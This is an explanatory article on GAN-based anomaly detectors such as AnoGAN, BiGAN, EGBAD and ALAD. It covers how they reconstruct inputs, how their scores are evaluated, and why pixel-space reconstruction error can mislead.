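# Reconstruction-based anomaly detection with GANs: measuring the error in feature space or in pixel space

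## What is a reconstruction-based anomaly detector, and how is one scored?

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that differ markedly from the data a system has learned from. Those data are called normal data, which does not mean that they follow a normal (bell-curve) distribution. Any other input is called an anomaly or, in much of the machine-learning literature, an out-of-distribution input. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies as the points x where p⁺(x), the probability density of normal data, is at or below some small threshold. In most applications p⁺ is unknown, so a detector needs a substitute for it. A reconstruction-based detector uses a model that has learned to reconstruct normal data, and treats a large reconstruction error on a new input as a sign that the input is anomalous.

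*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery* (Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues, 2017), for example, describes AnoGAN, a detector that looks for disease in cross-sectional scans of the retina (optical coherence tomography) without training on examples of disease. By the researchers' account, it was the first to use a generative adversarial network (GAN) for this purpose. They trained the GAN only on healthy tissue, using a million patches of 64 by 64 pixels from 270 scan volumes of healthy subjects. The test set held 8,192 patches from ten other healthy cases and ten cases with fluid in the retina. Retina specialists had outlined the fluid pixel by pixel, but the researchers used these outlines only to grade the result.

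Leaving anomalies out of training is often the only practical option, as Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*. Anomalies are rare, so labelled examples are hard to collect, and one kind may look nothing like another. Some, such as a new form of network intrusion, are unknown until they happen. A classifier trained on retinal fluid would have learned to recognise fluid, but AnoGAN also responded to small bright lesions that the annotations did not cover. Pang and colleagues call training on normal data alone semi-supervised, because someone has to confirm that the data are normal. Schlegl and colleagues call it unsupervised, and both names are common.

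### From input to alarm

The detector handles each input x in four steps.

1. An encoder E maps x to a latent vector z = E(x), a short list of numbers.
2. A generator G turns z back into a data point, the reconstruction x̂ = G(z).
3. A distance between x and x̂ becomes the anomaly score A(x). The simplest choice adds up the absolute differences between corresponding pixels.
4. If A(x) reaches a threshold, the system flags x as an anomaly.

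AnoGAN had no encoder, so it searched for z separately for each image. Later detectors trained an encoder, including ALAD, from *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (Zenati, Romain and colleagues, 2018). The encoder in ALAD's image version maps 3,072 pixel values to 100 numbers.

Ruff and colleagues point out that an unconstrained model could minimise its reconstruction error by copying every input unchanged, and would learn nothing about the data. A model that must pass everything through a short latent vector has to exploit regularities in its training data, which is all normal. Given a patch with fluid in it, such a model should return something like the nearest healthy patch, and the fluid should show up in the difference between input and output.

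So the method assumes that the model reconstructs normal inputs well and anomalies badly. Training works directly on the first part of this assumption but does nothing to ensure the second, since the training data contains no anomalies and no term in the objective rewards a bad reconstruction. Zenati and colleagues write only that poor reconstruction of anomalies is likely.

The threshold is chosen separately, based on the consequences of a mistake. Ruff and colleagues illustrate this with fraud detection. If a bank's analysts can review k alarms a day, a sensible threshold flags the k highest-scoring transactions each day. If a card company blocks cards automatically, it has to limit the share of honest customers whose cards it blocks and catch as much fraud as it can within that limit.

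### The generative adversarial network

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the GAN in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). It consists of two neural networks with opposed objectives. The generator G receives a random latent vector z and outputs a synthetic data point G(z). The discriminator D receives a data point, real or synthetic, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the point is real. Both networks train on a single quantity:

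min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E[·] means an average, not the encoder. The first average is over real data x, and the second is over random latent vectors z. Suppose D gives real images 0.9 and synthetic ones 0.1. Both terms are then log 0.9, and the sum is about −0.21, close to its upper limit of zero. If G improves until D gives synthetic images 0.6, the second term becomes log 0.4 and the sum drops to about −1.02. Training D raises the sum, and training G lowers it.

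In each round, the training program draws a batch of real examples and a batch of random vectors, adjusts D slightly, then adjusts G slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues used one step of D for each step of G. At equilibrium, the ideal end point of training, synthetic data have the same distribution as real data, and D can distinguish the two no better than chance. A GAN trained only on images of healthy retinas should therefore generate only healthy-looking retinas, so it is a candidate for the second step of the detector.

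A detector can use the outputs of the discriminator's intermediate layers as well as its final output. The discriminator, D, is a stack of layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the layer below into a new list. The list that an intermediate layer produces for an input is called that layer's features for that input. Training gives the features whatever form helps D separate real images from synthetic ones, so nobody chooses what they mean. AnoGAN's discriminator has four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image.

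The last step turns the features into a single probability. Leaving aside any added constant, Ruff and colleagues write it as D(x) = σ(w · f(x)), where f(x) is the list of features in the final intermediate layer and w is a list of learned weights. The weighted sum w · f(x), called the logit, can be any number, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps it into the range from 0 to 1. With features (2, 0, 1) and weights (0.5, −1, 1), the logit is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and the probability is about 0.88. Features (0, 1, 3) give the same logit and probability, although they differ from the first set at every position.

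### Measuring how well a detector works

A score is useful if it ranks anomalies above normal inputs. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input.

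Suppose three normal inputs have scores 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalies have scores 3 and 5. These form six pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. The anomaly has the higher score in every pair except 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score anomalies lower than normal inputs. Ruff and colleagues trained an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together, without a discriminator) on handwritten digits. It reached an AUROC of 1.00 on digits overlaid with stripes and 0.40 on digits that had only changed size.

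AUROC needs no threshold. The other common measures do, and they count what happens once somebody has set one. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are anomalies. Recall is the share of all anomalies that the detector flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either of them is low. The same five inputs give quite different figures as the threshold moves:

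| Flag scores of at least | Inputs flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows how its threshold was chosen. Zenati and colleagues flagged the top 20% of scores for KDD99, a set of network connection records, and the top 15% for Arrhythmia, a set of heart measurements, because those were roughly the shares of anomalies in the data. In deployment, that share would be unknown. Attacks outnumber ordinary connections in KDD99 by about four to one, so the experimenters treated the ordinary connections as the anomalies. Researchers now tend to disclose such choices. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial machinery, reports F1 at the threshold that scores best on the test data, labels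 that threshold an oracle, and uses AUROC for its main comparisons.

AUROC does not reflect how rare anomalies are. On a test set with 100 anomalies and 100 normal inputs, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs raises 95 alarms, of which 90 are correct. With 100 anomalies among 10,000 normal inputs, it raises 590 alarms, of which 500 are false. Precision falls from 0.95 to 0.15, but AUROC stays the same. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) therefore reports average precision instead of AUROC. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each threshold, weighted by the recall that threshold adds, and it approximates the area under the precision-recall curve.

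McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) weaken the case against AUROC in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They show that the area under the precision-recall curve is not in general the better measure for comparing models when one class is rare, and that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positive cases are more frequent. AUROC is a fair way to compare how well pixel distances and feature distances rank the same test set. But to estimate how many alarms an operator could trust, one needs precision at the rate of anomalies expected in use.

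### Which class counts as normal

Large collections of real, labelled anomalies are scarce, so most image experiments use classification datasets instead. In the one-class protocol, the experimenter treats one class as normal and all the others as anomalies. Zenati and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained a detector on one class, tested it on all ten, repeated this for each class, and averaged the ten AUROCs. They did the same with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

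The reverse protocol holds out a single class as the anomaly and pools the rest as normal. Di Mattia, Galeone and colleagues (2019) used it in *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* to compare GAN detectors on handwritten digits and clothing images. Ahmed and Courville recommend it for object recognition, since a deployed classifier knows many classes and occasionally encounters an object from none of them. They also object that when people model a single class in practice, the anomalies of interest tend to be subtle variations of the same object, whereas the one-class protocol may treat cats as normal and trucks as anomalies. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) takes the milder view that both situations occur in practice.

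Results from the two protocols are not directly comparable. A detector that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the share of anomalies in the test set, which is about 0.9 when nine of ten equal classes are anomalous and about 0.1 when one is. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 under both protocols, but the task changes. A model trained on nine classes learns a much wider range of shapes and textures, and may then handle the tenth class too. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* gives this as the reason a rival method, which depends on its network failing on unfamiliar data, did markedly worse under the reverse protocol. Reconstruction depends on the same kind of failure, so it probably faces the same risk. The size of the effect also varies with the data. The detector in *Transformaly* (2021) still reached an AUROC of 0.90 on CIFAR-10 with one class held out, but on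 DIOR, a set of aerial photographs, its performance dropped sharply when the number of normal classes went from one to many.

### Statistical and semantic anomalies

Anomalies can also be divided into statistical and semantic ones. Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, imagine a detector trained on photographs of birds, most of them against the sky. A bird on grass is a statistical anomaly because the green background gives the image unusual pixel values, even though it shows a bird. An airplane in the sky is a semantic anomaly because it isn't a bird, although its pixels look much like those of the training pictures. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a dog among cats, where a white cat may be closer to the dog, pixel by pixel, than to the other cats.

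Semantic anomalies differ statistically from normal data, although Škvára and colleagues say the two cannot be told apart statistically. If the normal data are bird photographs, a photograph of an airplane has a low probability under their distribution, like any other anomaly, but no simple low-level measurement of it is unusual.

Detectors rank differently depending on whether the anomalies are statistical or semantic. After inspecting the images, Škvára and colleagues classed handwritten digits, clothing and factory defects as statistical anomalies, and most classes of CIFAR-10 and SVHN as semantic ones. Autoencoder-type models had the best average rank on the statistical image sets, though seldom by a significant margin. On the semantic sets, a GAN variant came first by a wide margin when the experimenters could tune each method on some known anomalies, and last when they could not. A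 ranking is therefore poor evidence about photographs if it was obtained on digits, and poor evidence about settings without known anomalies if it relied on them for tuning.

Retinal fluid is closer to a statistical anomaly than a semantic one. Schlegl and colleagues describe diseased patches as differing from their reconstructions in intensity and texture, which a pixel comparison can detect. Ahmed and Courville prefer to judge detectors only on semantic anomalies, because a change of camera should not raise an alarm but an unknown type of vehicle in front of a self-driving car should. Their argument is persuasive for object recognition, the setting they assume, but a carpet factory needs to detect cuts in the weave, which are statistical anomalies.

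## How does a GAN produce a reconstruction of a given input?

A GAN's generator maps a latent vector z to an image G(z), but GAN training does not provide a way to find a latent vector that would produce a given image x. A reconstruction-based detector has to find one, either by searching for it, as AnoGAN did, or by using an encoder that computes it in a single pass. If the vector is a poor choice, the reconstruction of a normal image will be inaccurate and the image will look like an anomaly.

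### Searching for the latent vector

AnoGAN's search is feasible because a GAN's latent space is smooth. Nearby latent vectors produce similar images, so small moves can gradually improve the match to a query image. After training the GAN, Schlegl and colleagues ran the following procedure for each query image x.

1. Draw a random latent vector z and generate G(z).
2. Compute a loss that grows with the difference between G(z) and x.
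3. Use backpropagation, the method that normally trains a network's weights, to find how the loss changes with each coordinate of z, and shift the coordinates slightly so that the loss falls.
4. Repeat for 500 steps. The last image is the reconstruction.

The weights of both networks stay frozen throughout, and only z moves. Most of the loss comes from the residual loss, a sum over all pixels:

L_R(z) = Σ |x − G(z)|

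The residual loss is the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the input and the generated image. For a three-pixel image with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and a generated image with values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, it is 0.1 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.4. With a perfect generator and a perfect search, it would be zero for every normal image. The total loss adds a second term that compares discriminator features, with a weight of 0.9 on the residual loss and 0.1 on the second term. The total loss at the final step is also the anomaly score, and a map of the pixel differences shows where the anomaly is.

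The residual loss does not keep z in the region from which training drew its latent vectors, so the search might find a vector outside that region from which G produces a good copy of an anomaly. AnoGAN's feature term is meant to keep the generated image close to the normal data. In *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, a study from Airbus, Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018) instead explicitly penalized improbable latent vectors. They trained on the handwritten digits 1 to 9 and searched for reconstructions of all ten digits. More than half of the zeros had errors well above those of the other digits. They also found that accurate reconstructions needed many steps, which made each query slow.

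Step 3 is the slow part because it requires a forward and a backward pass through the generator every time. Zenati and colleagues timed AnoGAN against ALAD, their own detector with an encoder, on the same graphics card.

| Data | Inputs per batch | AnoGAN | ALAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 32 | 10,496 ms | 10.5 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 10,774 ms | 10.5 ms |
| KDD99 | 50 | 1,235 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Arrhythmia | 32 | 1,102 ms | 41 ms |

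On SVHN, AnoGAN took about a third of a second per image. At that rate, it would need nearly four days to process a million images, while ALAD would need under six minutes.

Schlegl and colleagues had tested an adversarially trained autoencoder, which has a built-in encoder. It reached an AUROC of only 0.73 on the retinal patches, against 0.89 for AnoGAN, and they observed that it adapted too readily to the diseased images. An encoder therefore has to be fast without enabling the model to reconstruct any image it is given.

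### Training an encoder together with the generator

The simplest way to get an encoder E is to generate many images from known latent vectors and train E to recover the vectors. But E then learns only from generated images. A GAN almost never matches the distribution of real photographs exactly, so the real inputs E later receives differ from the images it was trained on.

Two groups independently proposed a better method. *Adversarial Feature Learning* (Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl, 2016) called it the bidirectional GAN, or BiGAN, and *Adversarially Learned Inference* (Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues, 2016) called it ALI. The two models are the same except that ALI's encoder samples z from a distribution that depends on x, whereas BiGAN's encoder always gives the same z for the same x.

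In both, the discriminator receives a pair consisting of an image and a latent vector. Some pairs come from the encoder, which takes a real image x and adds E(x). The others come from the generator, which takes a random z and adds G(z). The discriminator learns to tell which of the two networks a pair came from, and E and G together learn to make that impossible:

min over G and E, max over D of E[log D(x, E(x))] + E[log(1 − D(G(z), z))]

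As before, E[·] is an average and E(·) is the encoder. Training never computes G(E(x)), so the link between this objective and reconstruction is not obvious. Donahue and colleagues give an intuitive argument for it. Suppose E maps a photograph x to z, but G turns z into a different photograph. The pair (x, z) can then only have come from the encoder, because the generator would have paired z with the other photograph, so a perfect discriminator would output 1 for it. To leave a perfect discriminator uncertain, both networks must be able to make every pair, which means that E(x) = z and G(z) = x. Substituting one equation into the other gives G(E(x)) = x and E(G(z)) = z.

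They also prove this. At the optimum, the two kinds of pair have the same joint distribution (each combination of image and latent vector is equally likely from either source), the discriminator outputs 1/2, and E and G are inverses of each other. The proof covers almost every x that the data distribution can produce. For a detector trained on normal data, it therefore implies faithful reconstructions of normal inputs at the optimum, but it does not cover anomalies.

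*Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection* (Zenati, Foo and colleagues, 2018) turned BiGAN into a detector that later work calls EGBAD. At test time, EGBAD reconstructs an image with one pass through E and one through G, instead of AnoGAN's 500 search steps. Its score keeps AnoGAN's form, with a weight of 0.9 on the pixel distance and 0.1 on a discriminator term. For images of digits, the discriminator passes the image through two convolutional layers and the latent vector through one fully connected layer of 512 units, then joins the results and sends them through a layer of 1,024 units to the output. EGBAD took 8 to 9 milliseconds per batch of digits, compared with about 7 seconds for AnoGAN, and was more accurate.

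### Why the inverse is only approximate

The theorem describes an optimum that training may never reach. Donahue and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that their trained encoders and generators were approximate inverses but rarely exact ones. Dumoulin and colleagues found that ALI's reconstructions were as crisp as its other images but often got the position, colour or style of an object wrong, and in extreme cases the object itself. The errors were worse on CIFAR-10 than on simpler datasets, which they took as a sign of underfitting.

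Small errors of this kind can be as damaging to a detector as large ones. In *Combining GANs and AutoEncoders for Efficient Anomaly Detection*, Carrara, Amato and colleagues (2020) show a normal object that EGBAD reconstructed with a slight rotation. A human inspector would see nothing wrong with it, but every edge in the reconstruction is slightly offset from the same edge in the input, so the pixel differences add up to a high score and a false alarm. They tested EGBAD on MVTec AD, a benchmark of more than 5,000 photographs of industrial products and materials, some with defects. EGBAD's mean AUROC was 0.60, and it was below 0.5 for hazelnuts, metal nuts and screws.

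*ALICE* (Li et al., 2017) attributes poor reconstruction partly to the objective, because matching the encoder's and generator's joint distributions does not determine which latent vector belongs to which image. Its example has two images, x₁ and x₂, and two latent vectors, z₁ and z₂, all equally common. Suppose the encoder maps each image to the latent vector with the same index with probability δ, and to the other one otherwise. The generator maps latent vectors back to images in the same way. The encoder's pairs and the generator's pairs then have the same distribution for every value of δ, so every value is optimal under the objective. An image is reconstructed correctly if both steps keep the pairing or both swap it, which happens with probability δ² + (1 − δ)². Reconstruction is therefore perfect at δ = 1 or δ = 0, but it succeeds 82% of the time at δ = 0.9 and 50% of the time at δ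 = 0.5, even though every generated image looks real.

BiGAN avoids this ambiguity in theory, because its encoder and generator involve no randomness. Li and colleagues argue that this restriction makes the distributions harder to fit in practice and causes the underfitting that Dumoulin and colleagues saw. When they trained a BiGAN on pictures of cars, its reconstructions had the right shapes but lost the textures.

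More worryingly, Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017) prove in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* that the BiGAN objective can be nearly optimal even when the encoder has learned nothing about images. Their construction assumes that a few pixels in each image, say every hundredth, contain random noise that no viewer would notice. The encoder copies those noisy pixels and outputs them as the latent vector. The generator stores a limited set of real images, uses the latent vector to pick one, and writes the noise back into it. The encoder's pairs and the generator's pairs therefore both consist of a realistic image and a latent vector that matches its noisy pixels. The discriminator cannot detect that the generator has only a limited set of images, provided the set is somewhat larger than the discriminator's number of parameters.

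In such a model, the reconstruction of x would be whichever stored image the noise in x selects. It would have no connection to what x depicts, so the anomaly score would be meaningless. Arora and colleagues prove only that this solution exists and leave open the possibility that training avoids it. Real BiGANs do produce recognisable reconstructions, so training evidently does not reach this solution completely. But the result means that a low value of the BiGAN objective is not evidence of good reconstruction.

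### Rewarding faithful reconstructions

The obvious remedy is to add a term that compares x with G(E(x)) during training. The property it encourages, that encoding and then generating returns the original input, is called cycle-consistency. Carrara and colleagues did this in CBiGAN, a version of EGBAD with two extra terms in the loss for E and G:

|x − G(E(x))| + |z − E(G(z))|

Each term is a sum of absolute differences, over pixels in the first and over latent coordinates in the second. Because the sums are large, their weight is only between 0.00001 and 0.0001. With these terms, mean AUROC on MVTec AD rose from 0.60 to 0.77, and mean balanced accuracy (the average of the fractions of defective and normal images classified correctly, at the best threshold) rose from 0.61 to 0.76. AUROC improved in 14 of the 15 categories, including wire grids, where it rose from 0.54 to 0.99. It fell from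 0.58 to 0.53 on zippers, and Carrara and colleagues think this is because the dents that count as defects are small compared with the normal variation along a zipper's edge. Both models came from the same code and differed only in the weight on the extra terms, so this is good evidence that faithful reconstruction of normal data matters for detection.

Haloui and colleagues first trained a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator estimates a distance between the real and generated distributions instead of a probability. They chose it because an ordinary GAN often suffers mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the data, and any normal input from the missing part then looks anomalous. They then froze the generator and trained an encoder to minimise the squared pixel error between x and G(E(x)). When each digit in turn was treated as the anomaly, their detector had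 a higher area under the precision-recall curve than EGBAD for all ten digits, with 0.97 against 0.80 for zeros, for example, and 0.51 against 0.30 for ones. AnoGAN's successor, f-AnoGAN, also combined a Wasserstein GAN with an encoder.

This seems to conflict with an experiment by Dumoulin and colleagues, who found that an encoder trained after the GAN did worse than one trained jointly with it. On two-dimensional data with 25 clusters, the ordinary GAN covered 10.4 clusters on average over ten runs, while ALI, which trains the encoder jointly, covered 13.4. Adding an encoder to the best GAN afterwards could not recover the clusters it had missed. The Airbus detector started from a generator with better coverage, and its encoder was trained directly on the reconstruction error of real data, unlike the two encoders added afterwards in the earlier experiment. These two differences probably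 explain the better result, but the Airbus study changed both at once, so their effects cannot be separated.

Training on pixel errors has a cost of its own. Li and colleagues note that a squared pixel loss tends to make images blurry, and they wanted reconstructions as sharp as a GAN's other images. ALICE therefore replaces the pixel loss with a second discriminator, D_xx, which receives two images at a time. It learns to distinguish a real image paired with itself, (x, x), from the same image paired with its reconstruction, (x, G(E(x))):

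min over G and E, max over D_xx of E[log D_xx(x, x)] + E[log(1 − D_xx(x, G(E(x))))]

The optimum requires the reconstruction to equal the input. The discriminator must receive both images together. When Li and colleagues instead gave it the original or the reconstruction alone, the model learned to output realistic cars that were not the input cars. A discriminator that receives one image can check only whether it looks real, not whether it matches the other. Receiving both should make it easy to detect a model like the one Arora and colleagues constructed, since the input and its reconstruction would show different scenes.

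Li and colleagues justify the new term with the conditional entropy H(x|z), the uncertainty about x that remains once z is known. It is zero only if z determines x. In the two-image example, it is zero at δ = 0 and δ = 1 and largest at δ = 0.5, so reducing it removes precisely the solutions with bad reconstructions. The entropy is hard to compute, but they prove that the cycle-consistency loss is never smaller than it, so reducing the loss lowers an upper bound on the entropy.

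To test how reliably this works, Li and colleagues trained ALICE and ALI on points from five separate clusters, with 576 different settings each. They scored the generated points for plausibility and variety on a scale where the true data scored 4.98. ALICE scored above 4.5 in 77% of the runs, while ALI's scores varied widely. ALI's reconstructed points fell within the clusters, but frequently in the wrong one. An autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the three but produced the least realistic points. On real images, they used feature matching, which trains the generator to reproduce the average discriminator features of real data, to help the adversarial term get close to its optimum.

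### ALAD's three discriminators

ALAD takes ALICE as its starting point and adds two components meant to stabilise training. The first is a third discriminator, D_zz, which does for latent vectors what D_xx does for images. It learns to distinguish (z, z) from (z, E(G(z))). The complete objective is the sum of three parts, which E and G minimise and the discriminators maximise:

- V_xz = E[log D_xz(x, E(x))] + E[log(1 − D_xz(G(z), z))]
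- V_xx = E[log D_xx(x, x)] + E[log(1 − D_xx(x, G(E(x))))]
- V_zz = E[log D_zz(z, z)] + E[log(1 − D_zz(z, E(G(z))))]

The ALAD paper prints the second half of each line as 1 − log D instead of log(1 − D), which is almost certainly a misprint. With 1 − log D, a discriminator could raise its objective without limit by pushing its output for reconstructions towards zero, and the paper's formula for the optimal discriminator would not hold.

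The second component is spectral normalisation, which Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues introduced in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The spectral norm of that matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector, and dividing the matrix by its spectral norm makes that factor 1. For example, a matrix that triples one coordinate and halves another has a spectral norm of 3. After the division, it leaves the first coordinate unchanged and shrinks the second to a sixth of its value. The normalisation prevents a small change in the input from causing a very large jump in the discriminator's output, which makes GAN training steadier. Miyato and colleagues applied the technique to the discriminator, and Zenati and colleagues found that it also helped in the encoder.

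For images, ALAD's encoder and generator have four convolutional layers each. D_xx is smaller. It stacks the two images as colour channels, passes them through two convolutional layers with 64 and 128 filters, and reduces the result to a single number. D_xz processes the image and the latent vector separately before joining them, as in EGBAD. Training runs for at most 100 passes through the normal data and stops early if there is no progress for ten passes. After training, ALAD uses only one of the three discriminators, D_xx, whose features it needs to compute the anomaly score.

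### What the additions contributed

Zenati and colleagues ran an ablation study, training versions of ALAD with and without each of its two new components. The baseline is ALICE. They report AUROC averaged over the ten one-class tasks for images, and F1 for tabular data.

| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | KDD99 | Arrhythmia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE baseline | 0.519 | 0.570 | 0.955 | 0.491 |
| With D_zz | 0.529 | 0.536 | 0.951 | 0.512 |
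| With spectral normalisation | 0.551 | 0.599 | 0.949 | 0.515 |
| With both (ALAD) | 0.575 | 0.607 | 0.950 | 0.497 |

Spectral normalisation and D_zz together improved results on SVHN, with spectral normalisation responsible for more of the gain. On CIFAR-10, D_zz on its own lowered performance. The reported spread is about ±0.13, far larger than any of the differences, and Zenati and colleagues describe the effect as minimal. Much of that spread probably reflects differences in difficulty between classes. On KDD99, the plain baseline did best, by a margin too small to matter. On Arrhythmia, each component helped on its own, but the two together gave almost no improvement. The paper's main comparison reports an F1 of 0.515 for ALAD on Arrhythmia, which matches the version without D_zz, not the full model.

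The best image results are modestly above the AUROC of 0.5 that guessing gives. More stable training raised ALAD's AUROC only slightly, from barely above chance.

The ablation also doesn't measure the effect of D_xx, the component most directly responsible for faithful reconstruction. Every version in the table includes D_xx because ALAD computes its score from that discriminator's features. The closest available test compares EGBAD with CBiGAN, where a reconstruction term raised AUROC by 0.17, but it used industrial photographs and a pixel loss instead of a discriminator.

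## What goes wrong when reconstruction error is measured in pixels?

To compare an input x with its reconstruction x̂, a detector usually uses either the L1 distance, as in AnoGAN's residual loss, or the L2 distance:

L1(x, x̂) = Σ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

L2(x, x̂) = √(Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²)

In both, i runs over every pixel value in the image. L2 is the Euclidean distance. Many papers instead report the mean squared error (MSE), which is L2 squared, divided by the number of values. For images of the same size, MSE gives the same ranking as L2.

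Tuluptceva, Bakker and colleagues (2019) observe in *Perceptual Image Anomaly Detection* that GAN detectors usually compare images using L1 or MSE, although neither matches how people judge similarity. For ALAD, Zenati and colleagues reject what they call the obvious choice, Euclidean distance, because images with similar visual features are not necessarily close by that measure.

### A strip of eight pixels

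Suppose the input is a row of eight alternating black (0) and white (1) pixels, 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1. One model returns the same stripes shifted by one pixel, 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0. Another returns uniform grey, 0.5 everywhere. Every pixel in the shifted row is off by 1, so its L2 distance from the input is √8. Every pixel in the grey row is off by 0.5, so its distance is √(8 × 0.25) = √2.

| Strip | L1 from input | L2 from input | Mean absolute difference between neighbours |
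|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Displaced stripes | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |
| Uniform grey | 4 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both pixel distances are smaller for the blank grey strip than for the correct pattern shifted slightly. The last column shows a very simple feature, how stripy the row is, which ranks the two reconstructions correctly. On this feature, the shifted stripes match the input exactly and the grey strip is off by 1.

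The example is extreme because the stripes are as narrow as the displacement. If the input is 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 and the model moves the edge by one pixel, only one pixel is wrong. The L2 distance is then 1, while a grey strip's is still 1.41, so the better reconstruction has the lower error. Pixel distance is least reliable for fine detail such as hair, fabric or wire.

### Pixels in isolation

Each term in the L1 and L2 sums involves only one pixel position, so scrambling the pixels of two images in the same way doesn't change the distance between them. Wang and Bovik (2009) demonstrate this in *Mean Squared Error* with a photograph and a noisy copy of it, sorting the pixels by intensity. The noise became much more visible, but the MSE stayed the same. The sign of each error doesn't affect the distance either. Adding a constant to every pixel only brightens a picture, while randomly adding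 or subtracting that constant at each pixel ruins it, yet both changes give the same MSE.

Pixel distance can miss an anomaly that differs from its surroundings only in texture. Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, tested this on brain scans of healthy adults. They altered a disc with a radius of 20 pixels in each scan and used a blurred copy of the healthy scan as the reconstruction. In one version they shuffled the pixels inside the disc, which destroys its texture but keeps its average brightness. In another they painted the disc a flat grey close to the brain's average brightness. The pixel residual found the two about equally well, so even an extreme change of texture made little difference.

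Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity to Autoencoders*, found the same weakness in photographs of woven fabric. An L2 residual easily picked out metal pins lying on the cloth, because their brightness was very different from the cloth's, but it had trouble with a cut in the weave. The autoencoder had correctly left the cut out of its reconstruction, but the threads and the cut had similar grey values, so the residual there was small.

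Bergmann and colleagues replaced L2 with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches and equals 1 for identical patches. On images of nanofibres, the AUROC for classifying individual pixels rose from 0.688 to 0.966. They changed the training loss as well as the score, so some of the gain may come from training. However, adding features from a pretrained network to the training loss, while still scoring in pixels, did not help on either of the two fabrics they also tested.

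### Small misalignments

Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, argue that a small translation can produce a large pixel error although a person would barely notice the change. Wang and Bovik measured this on a portrait of Einstein that they had distorted in several ways:

| Distortion | MSE from the original |
|---|---|
| Blur | 308 |
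| Added noise | 309 |
| Rotation, in either direction | 577 and 590 |
| Zooming out | 694 |
| Shift to the right or left | 871 and 873 |

The shifted portraits look almost the same as the original. The blurred portrait is visibly degraded, yet its MSE is only about a third of theirs.

GAN reconstructions often contain errors of this sort, such as the slightly rotated objects that EGBAD produced. Bergmann and colleagues show how these errors can hide a real defect. They drew grey strokes and dots on a checkerboard and passed it through an autoencoder trained only on clean checkerboards. The reconstruction left out the strokes and dots, but it also put the edges of the squares slightly out of place. In the L2 residual, the edges were as bright as the defects.

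SSIM only partly solves this problem. When each strip is treated as a single patch, with the constants that Bergmann and colleagues used, SSIM with the input is −0.89 for the displaced strip and 0.11 for the grey strip, so the grey strip also scores higher on SSIM. The same happens with the portrait, where SSIM is 0.40 for the right shift and 0.64 for the blur. CW-SSIM, a wavelet-based variant, reverses that order, with 0.93 for the shift and 0.60 for the blur. A useful feature space needs to both compare neighbourhoods and tolerate displacement, which are separate properties.

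### Large backgrounds

Pixel distance gives every pixel equal weight, so a large area with small errors can outweigh a small area with large ones. For example, an anomaly might cover 100 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 patch, with an error of 0.5 at each of those pixels and 0.02 at each of the others. The L1 score is then 50 + 79.9, or about 130. A normal patch that is a little harder to reconstruct, with an error of 0.035 everywhere, scores about 143 and looks more anomalous.

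L2 handles this case better because squaring gives more weight to concentrated errors. The sum of squares is 26.6 for the anomalous patch and 5.0 for the normal one. But for a faint anomaly with an error of 0.1 per pixel, the sum falls to 2.6, and L2 also scores the normal patch as more anomalous. Squaring also gives more weight to misplaced edges, which are concentrated errors too.

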